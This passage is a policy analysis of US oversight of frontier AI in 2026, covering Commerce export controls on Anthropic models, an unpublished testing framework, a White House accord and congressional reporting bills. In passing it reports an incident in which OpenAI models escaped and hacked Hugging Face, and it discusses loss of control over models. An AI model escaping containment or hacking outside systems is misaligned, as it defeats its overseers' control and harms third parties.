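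In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that BIS lacked this power. That reading is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power an agency may already have.

The government could make at least two arguments in reply. The first is that a foreign company might ask a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, in effect extracting part of the technology. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* answers with a comparison to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from the version of a program that computers run, yet the rules do not treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

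Rozenshtein suggests that Commerce could instead argue that some answers are controlled technology because they contain information needed to develop or use controlled items, such as tools for cyberattacks. This argument seems more promising, but it would justify controls on dangerous answers rather than on all use of the model. Controls on the weights would be easiest to defend. They would have affected Anthropic's foreign employees but not its customers, who never receive the weights.

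Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer whose employees in Canada could not use Fable, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, which probably left the court little to decide. No court ruled on the legal basis of the 2023 reporting duty either, but complying with this letter was far more burdensome, because Anthropic lost its best product for almost three weeks.

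### Anthropic's promises in return

Lutnick eased the restrictions in stages. On 26 June a second letter allowed certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos. Commerce withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. By then it had trained a new filter that, by Anthropic's figures, blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

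Lutnick said BIS had evaluated the remaining risk of diversion, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. He also wrote that officials had worked to ensure Fable had "alignment" with American interests, Bove (2026) reported for *Fortune*. AI researchers use that word to mean that a model pursues the goals its developers intend, but Lutnick may have meant something broader.

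The withdrawal came with conditions. Lutnick said in a letter that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models, and inform it of malicious activity (quoted in Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026, *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). Commerce reserved the right to require a license again if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

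In practice this created a reporting requirement for one company. Anthropic publicly promised to give officials earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, notify them of serious jailbreaks, and share its threat intelligence with them before publishing it. A company that ignored the 2023 reporting duty risked a fine of up to $10,000 and imprisonment of its executives. Anthropic risks losing worldwide sales of its best models, which Commerce could block with another letter, without prosecuting anyone.

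### OpenAI's limited release

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June as a limited preview for about 20 companies. OpenAI said it did so at the government's request and had shared the participants' names with officials. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved the participants, which implies more government control than OpenAI described. There is no public sign that Commerce sent OpenAI a letter like the one Anthropic received.

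OpenAI called the arrangement a short-term step that should not become the default, because it kept the best tools from users and cyber defenders. The administration cleared a broad launch by 8 July. For nearly two weeks, the chosen companies had a powerful model that their competitors could not buy. Thomas and colleagues report much criticism of the administration's choice of trusted companies as unfair and opaque.

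### The argument about licensing

The fullest criticism of these arrangements comes from Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. In *The Many Open Questions*, published by *Lawfare* in October 2026, Conner argues that the government now has a de facto licensing system for AI models, with rules that nobody outside the government can read. He had laid out the case in August in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the center. In his view, no single step created the system, but together the steps let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it first, and when the public can have it.

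Conner calls the export controls a "stark contradiction" of the June order's language on licensing. The text doesn't quite support that, since the order says only that section 3 authorizes no licensing, and Commerce was using a different law. His argument about the effect on companies is stronger, because a developer that had seen Anthropic lose its two best models on a Friday evening would hesitate to refuse a request from the same officials.

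However, OpenAI's case is less clear than he suggests. The company had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month before the model's limited launch, so its cooperation began before Commerce wrote to Anthropic. The letter may have led OpenAI to accept a delay, but it can't be why the company first went to officials.

"Licensing" also suggests a more orderly process than the one that existed. A normal license has published criteria, an application process and some way to appeal. It would apply to every developer, whereas Commerce imposed its requirement on one. The arrangement is less burdensome than a licensing law for most companies, but it is harder to predict and easier to abuse. Conner gives the hypothetical example of an administration that lets one political party use a new model before an election and denies access to the other.

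The administration describes its policy as cooperation with industry. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) credits Trump with eliminating Biden's "overreaching and harmful AI policies," and in the June order the administration promises to harden computer systems without burdensome regulation. By this account, the framework is voluntary, and the action against Anthropic was a response to a specific threat and ended when the company dealt with it. The quick return of both models supports this explanation of the Anthropic action. But it is harder to believe that the framework is voluntary when Commerce has reserved the option to reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks its promises.

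Some critics of the process accept that the government needs a power of this sort. Conner thinks Congress may need to let the president restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure and court review. Anthropic also says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set by statute. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for such a power days before the letter arrived.

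### A framework that outsiders cannot read

The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August, close to its deadline, but declined to publish it. On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump to release it. Several senators also asked for information. The administration was still refusing in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

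Conner lists some unanswered questions, including which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Britain's AI testing body helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its launch, and a bar on sharing models with foreign governments would end this useful independent check.

Parts of the testing are classified for good reasons. Developers could train their models to do well on published test tasks, and detailed results might show attackers what a model can do. But neither reason applies to the framework's deadlines, its rules for choosing trusted partners, or what happens when a company and the NSA disagree. BIS published its draft rule in 2024, including the threshold and schedule, but promised to keep companies' answers confidential.

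### The accord of September

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" for all AI, whereas researchers normally use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than people. An order Trump signed the same day told federal agencies to adopt the administration's term. The order did not change the legal definition of AI, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), so laws that refer to AI still mean the same thing.

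*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the accord is one page long and calls for "four layers of controls and auditing," including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* says the layers cover internal and external audits and board scrutiny. Trump called the agreement "morally binding," which means no court can enforce it. The accord refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations," leaving room for firmer rules.

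Basu's account of the accord mentions no duty to report anything to the government or the public. As he describes it, companies check themselves and hire others to check them, and their boards oversee the process. The audits may produce valuable information, but officials would see it only if a company chose to share it or a later rule required it.

Basu presents the accord as the federal government's response to a series of AI safety failures. Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei called the accord only "a start."

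The accord became somewhat more concrete in December. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), the White House said on 3 December that the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The White House listed SpaceX, which owns xAI, in xAI's place. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors will start a month before there are common standards to audit against. Illinois's audit law, by contrast, specifies what the auditor must check.

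### Compared with the 2023 duty

The table compares the three measures of 2026 with the reporting duty in Executive Order 14110.

| | 2023 duty | June framework | Export controls on Anthropic | September accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Mandatory, under the Defense Production Act | Voluntary | Mandatory, with criminal and civil penalties | Voluntary |
| Coverage | Models above 10^26 operations, biological models above 10^23, and large clusters | Models above a classified level of cyber capability | Two models from one company | Six companies |
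| Content | Training plans, security, holders of weights, test results | Access to models before release | A license for foreign access, later replaced by promises to share information | Internal controls, audits and board oversight |
| Secrecy | Public rules, confidential answers | Unpublished rules, classified tests | Letter public only after a leak | Public text |
| Ease of reversal | A president's signature | A president's signature, or an unannounced change | Another letter | A company can leave |

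The June framework chooses models by measuring their capability directly, which is a better method than the 2023 order's. It can therefore cover a powerful model trained with less than 10^26 operations, which the state laws miss. The disadvantage is that a developer has to ask the NSA whether its model is covered, and can't ask until there is a model to test. Tech Policy Press proposes using a classified assessment, like a compute threshold, only as a first screen, and adding incident reports and checks for later changes to a model.

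The threshold also considers only cyber capabilities, whereas the 2023 duty covered biological weapons and models that might evade human control. The June order would not cover a model that gives dangerous help with a biological virus but is mediocre at hacking. The federal testing center may still examine such a model under its separate agreements.

Officials can also test a covered model themselves before its release, instead of waiting for the developer's results as they would have under BIS's proposed rule. But the new arrangements are not known to give the government regular notice of planned training runs, a list of large clusters, or details of who holds each model's weights. They focus on models that are nearly ready, when the developer has had to protect the weights for months.

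### Speed and uncertainty

One could conclude from these events that revoking a reporting requirement hardly matters, because another order can restore oversight. The administration wrote its framework in about two months, whereas Biden's Commerce Department took more than ten months to propose a reporting rule and never finished it. Before the framework was finished, a single letter from Commerce had led Anthropic to withdraw two models within hours.

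That speed depended on staff, relationships and legal authority that the January 2025 revocation had left in place. The testing center still had staff and working relationships with developers, and Anthropic describes its new commitments as building on nearly two years of collaboration with the government. Commerce's leverage came from the Export Control Reform Act, which has no expiry date. But the new order could not give the government the reports that developers had not sent in the meantime.

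Commerce may also have less leverage than it appears to. If a court decided that using a model remotely is not an export, Commerce would lose the power it used against Anthropic, and developers would have less reason to accept inconvenient requests. They might still cooperate to win or keep government contracts and maintain good relations, but a company with something to hide could refuse at less risk.

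The greater weakness is that outsiders cannot tell what the arrangement requires or whether it is still operating. Because the framework is unpublished, officials can change it without notice, demand more from one company than from another, or let the testing lapse. Trump had to sign a public document to end the 2023 duty, but he or a successor could end this arrangement by no longer asking for models. The public might learn of it only if a developer mentioned it.

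## Bills in Congress that would put reporting into federal law

In early December 2026, no federal statute required frontier developers to report on their models. The three main proposals to change that were Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. Trump ended the 2023 reporting requirement by revoking an executive order, but a president could not revoke any of these proposals alone if they became law. All three still rely on the Commerce Department, and the summer version of the FRONTIER Act would have let unwilling officials prevent some of the reports from starting.

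### The three proposals

According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*, all three proposals would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, have it set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. The proposals differ mainly in who examines the models and what a developer needs before release.

| | FRONTIER (revised) | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
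|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan (Democrat) | Schiff (Democrat) | Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) |
| Who examines models | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Control over release | Government can block a dangerous model | Developer needs approval first | Model must meet federal standards; Commerce can block it |
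| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |

Schiff introduced MONITOR on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues call it a full licensing regime that would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. They consider SAFE the strongest of the three bills and FRONTIER the least prescriptive, since it sets no binding federal safety standards.

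The sponsors of SAFE published an outline two weeks before the draft. The outline would require safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties for violations, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Under the draft, evaluators would test models before internal use and before release. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The Commerce Secretary's power to order a halt in an emergency would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would start only after 18 months.

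Hashim and colleagues compare the powers the bills would grant, but not their thresholds, fines or budgets. The July version of FRONTIER, H.R. 9925, is the best guide to how Congress might set them.

### How FRONTIER changed

FRONTIER grew out of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a draft that Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte published in June. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety but judged it harmful on balance because it would override too many state laws. Industry, civil society and labor groups also opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

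On 23 July Obernolte, Trahan and four other members introduced the part of the draft on frontier models as a separate bill. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a forum post, points out that this took only seven weeks.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in July, would override fewer kinds of state law than the June draft, but indefinitely rather than for three years. It would bar states from adopting or enforcing any law that places "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits, and incident reporting. These are the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws. It is unclear whether "new" would spare laws already in force, but the ban on enforcing as well as adopting suggests that it would not.

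Trahan's revised bill would leave stronger state laws in place. Obernolte has not formally signed on, most likely because the bill does not preempt those laws, though Trahan says the two are still talking. Obernolte had promoted the July bill as giving developers "clear rules of the road," and the sponsors' summary said uniform standards would avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The revised bill would not prevent that patchwork, because states could still add their own requirements.

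### What the July version would have required

The July bill used the same threshold as the state laws, 10^26 operations including later training, and then sorted developers into tiers by financial criteria. The table shows the main duties. Each tier also had the duties of the tiers above it.

| Developer | Test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Trained, or began training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents to Commerce within 72 hours |
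| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending in 36 months | Publish a safety framework; hire an auditor every year; register; send Commerce a summary of risks from internal use every three months |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending in 36 months | Hire a licensed verifier, which reports to Commerce at least every six months |

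The July bill counted spending as well as revenue, so it covered some companies that the state laws mostly exempt. A laboratory with $200 million in revenue and $2 billion in AI spending over three years would have been "large" under the bill, but it would fall below the $500 million in annual revenue that triggers the main duties in California. However, a developer had to meet both the revenue and spending tests, so a laboratory that had spent $3 billion and earned only $40 million would have been exempt from the quarterly summaries.

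Developers would also have had to report more kinds of incidents than the state laws require, including loss of control over a model even if nobody was hurt, and any unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights. OpenAI would therefore probably have had to report the July escape in which its models hacked Hugging Face, if those models were above the compute threshold.

Any frontier developer that broke the reporting rules would face a fine of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation. A large developer that worked on a frontier model without registering would face a fine of $10,000 a day. The federal Attorney General could sue, and so could state attorneys general who had opted in to receive the reports.

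Developers would still not have had to announce training runs or list their clusters, two of the main things the 2023 duty covered. Registration, like the disclosure statements in New York and Illinois, would not have shown officials what a company was training. A very large developer's verifier could have learned about a coming run through its access to records and staff, but a smaller company would have had no verifier.

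Under the bill, the Commerce Secretary could also issue emergency orders suspending work on a model, or its use, for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk. A final order required written findings, lasted 90 days, and was renewable and subject to court review. Commerce had to send Congress a copy of every order within three days.

These orders would have been the government's only way to restrict a model because of such a risk. The clause looks like a response to the export controls on Anthropic, although Commerce could have argued that its concern was foreign military intelligence rather than an imminent catastrophe.

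### Duties that wait for officials

The July bill set out most of its duties in its text instead of leaving them to Commerce. It had no sunset clause and gave officials no general power to exempt companies. On these points it was much stronger than the Defense Production Act, which only permits officials to ask questions. But some of the duties could not start until officials had acted.

A very large developer had to hire a verifier within a year after Commerce first licensed one able to do the work. Commerce had 180 days to write the licensing rules but no deadline for granting a license, so the duty would never begin if Commerce never granted one.

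The incident-reporting requirement had a similar weakness. Developers would have to file reports through a mechanism that the new Under Secretary for AI Security was to set up within 180 days. If the Under Secretary missed that deadline, a developer could argue that it had nowhere to file. A court could order the Under Secretary to act, but only if someone harmed by the delay sued. A missed deadline is plausible, since Commerce missed its deadline in 2026 for listing burdensome state AI laws.

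The states' role also depended on federal officials. Only states that had opted in could sue, and state attorneys general could opt in "pursuant to" regulations that the Under Secretary was allowed, but not required, to write. Without those regulations, an unwilling administration could have claimed that no state had validly opted in. Congress could fix this by letting states opt in with a letter.

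The bill let the Under Secretary raise the compute and spending thresholds but not lower them. It also required the Under Secretary to choose thresholds that covered the models posing catastrophic risk, taking better training methods into account. But most of the models Anthropic released in 2026 were already below the compute threshold, and if the revised bill keeps the ban on lowering thresholds, only Congress could lower the threshold to cover them.

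The July text provided no money for the office that would read the reports, and registration fees could pay only for registration. The Under Secretary would have to review every developer's incident report and, from 2028, send Congress and the president a yearly summary without company names. Because the summary would cover only reviewed incidents, it would undercount them if the office fell behind, and Congress might conclude that little had gone wrong.

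The bill would have made licensed verifiers immune from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed. Yet in Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that supported the bill, praised a market of verifiers who are "accountable for real-world outcomes." The main penalty for a bad assessment would have been losing the license, which Commerce would have had to revoke. Developers would also have chosen their own verifiers, so a lenient one might have attracted more business.

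### A later administration that wants fewer reports

Suppose Congress passes the July text on 1 March 2027 and officials carry it out on time. Commerce could then receive incident reports by 28 August 2027, and large developers would register and publish their frameworks by 1 March 2028. Suppose also that a president who wants fewer reports takes office on 20 January 2029 but cannot get Congress to repeal the law.

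The schedule for summaries of internal-use risk could change most quickly. The July text allowed any "reasonable schedule" that a developer proposed and the Under Secretary accepted, so the new Under Secretary could agree to one summary a year instead of four, and nobody would have to announce the change.

Raising the compute threshold to 10^27 would take longer. If Commerce finished the rule in January 2030, the rule could take effect in July at the earliest. Commerce would also have to explain why the models no longer covered posed no catastrophic risk, and a court could strike down the rule if the explanation was weak.

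The administration could also stop suing companies that failed to report. States that had opted in could sue instead, but a federal case over the same violations would put theirs on hold. The Attorney General could then settle for a small fine, which would probably end the states' case as well. State lawsuits would therefore protect well against federal officials who did nothing, but poorly against officials who actively helped a developer.

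Even so, a cautious developer would have reason to keep reporting. Under a general federal law, the government normally has five years to sue for civil penalties. At $1 million a day, a company that withheld one required summary for two years could owe up to $730 million if the next administration decided to collect. The 2023 duty carried no comparable risk, because Trump canceled it.

Under the revised FRONTIER Act, the state laws would also stay in force. If Commerce accepted yearly summaries, a developer would still normally have to send California quarterly ones, and all three states would still get incident reports. The July text would have barred the states from collecting their own reports even if the same president cut back the federal ones. Dropping preemption therefore makes the reporting system more durable but less uniform than Obernolte wanted.

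MONITOR would work differently in this example. A developer that needs approval to release a model has to give officials enough information to get it, and loses sales if they do nothing. That is a much stronger incentive to report than a fine. A president who wanted fewer reports would have to approve models on very little evidence, which the law might allow if it leaves the standard of proof to Commerce. A system of release approvals could also miss a model that a company used only for its own research.

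SAFE would give the new president the most to dismantle, because government employees would do the testing. An administration could leave evaluator posts empty or send evaluators to companies for only a few days at a time. With an 18-month delay, a law passed on 1 March 2027 would mostly take effect on 1 September 2028, less than five months before the new president took office. By then, the evaluators would also have few records and little experience to pass on.

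SAFE's liability rule would be harder to weaken, at least if injured parties could sue without waiting for the Commerce Department to act. Lawsuits can force a company to hand over internal documents about its testing, but they start after someone has been harmed, so they are a poor substitute for regular reports.

### Reporting on AI that builds AI

Americans for Responsible Innovation, the advocacy group that campaigned for the federal testing institute, proposed in October 2026 that developers disclose how they use AI to build new models. Training compute cannot measure this use. If AI systems do more of the research, a developer's next model may arrive sooner than officials expect, whatever the size of the training run.

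The July version of FRONTIER would have covered this only indirectly, through the summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use. A developer could have decided that its research agents posed little catastrophic risk and left out how much of the work they were doing.

The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct the federal testing center to track how AI systems research and develop later models, according to the office of Rep. Whitesides. It responds to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the government to support work on tools for pacing automated AI development. The center would need the companies' internal figures to do this well, and requiring companies to disclose them would be the most reliable way to get them.

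SAFE would go further by letting the center require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on what goes into developing them. The center could also require a certain level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Officials could not enforce either requirement without regular reports on how the research was done.

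The hard part is choosing what to report. The share of code that AI writes is easy to count, but it may rise without speeding up research much. The share of research decisions that AI makes matters more, but two honest companies could measure it very differently. A law would probably have to let an agency set the definitions, which would again make reporting depend on officials who may be unwilling to act. Until the agency acted, Congress could at least require companies to provide a written description of how they use AI.

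### Prospects

On 25 June 2026, the House science committee approved Obernolte's bill to write the federal testing center into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). The same day, members introduced another House bill that would require frontier developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, 2026). Eleven AI bills cleared committee that summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

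FRONTIER was still waiting for a committee vote in late August. Suhas Subramanyam, one of its Democratic cosponsors, wanted that vote in September and hoped to add rules on containing models after the Hugging Face incident, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a Senate vote on a separate AI bill. But senators expected none of their chamber's AI bills to move soon, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026).

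The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors of any bill it has not passed would have to introduce it again. Democrats take control of Congress that month, so they will decide which bills get hearings and votes. That should help the three proposals, since four of their five sponsors are Democrats. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto whatever passes, so a reporting law will need Republican support.

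Maloy, a Utah Republican, supports SAFE partly because it leaves room for states to set their own safeguards. Representative Nathaniel Moran, another Republican, has argued that his party should answer voters' worries about AI with safeguards that still let the country move fast.

Large developers are less of an obstacle than they might seem. OpenAI has asked California for a stronger law, and Anthropic wants Congress to give the government the power to block unsafe releases. Schiff (2026) wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that the biggest companies were "clamoring for regulation." Critics such as David Sacks see this as evidence of regulatory capture, in which established companies support rules that hurt their smaller rivals more than themselves.

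That criticism applies better to the bills' licensing provisions than to their reporting requirements. Requiring a license for each release could favor companies with large legal departments and good contacts in Washington. Reporting costs much less, and the July version of FRONTIER required quarterly summaries only from companies that had spent at least $1 billion on AI. Large developers may also support a federal law because they hope it will replace the state ones, so Congress has good reason to look closely at any preemption clause they ask for.

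The White House may insist on such a clause. In its March 2026 recommendations to Congress, it said states should not regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon," according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. All three proposals leave stronger state laws in place, so Trump could veto any of them for that reason. Democrats might then have to accept some preemption to get a federal reporting duty. If they agreed to the July clause, developers could stop reporting to the states before Commerce had set up a way to receive federal reports.
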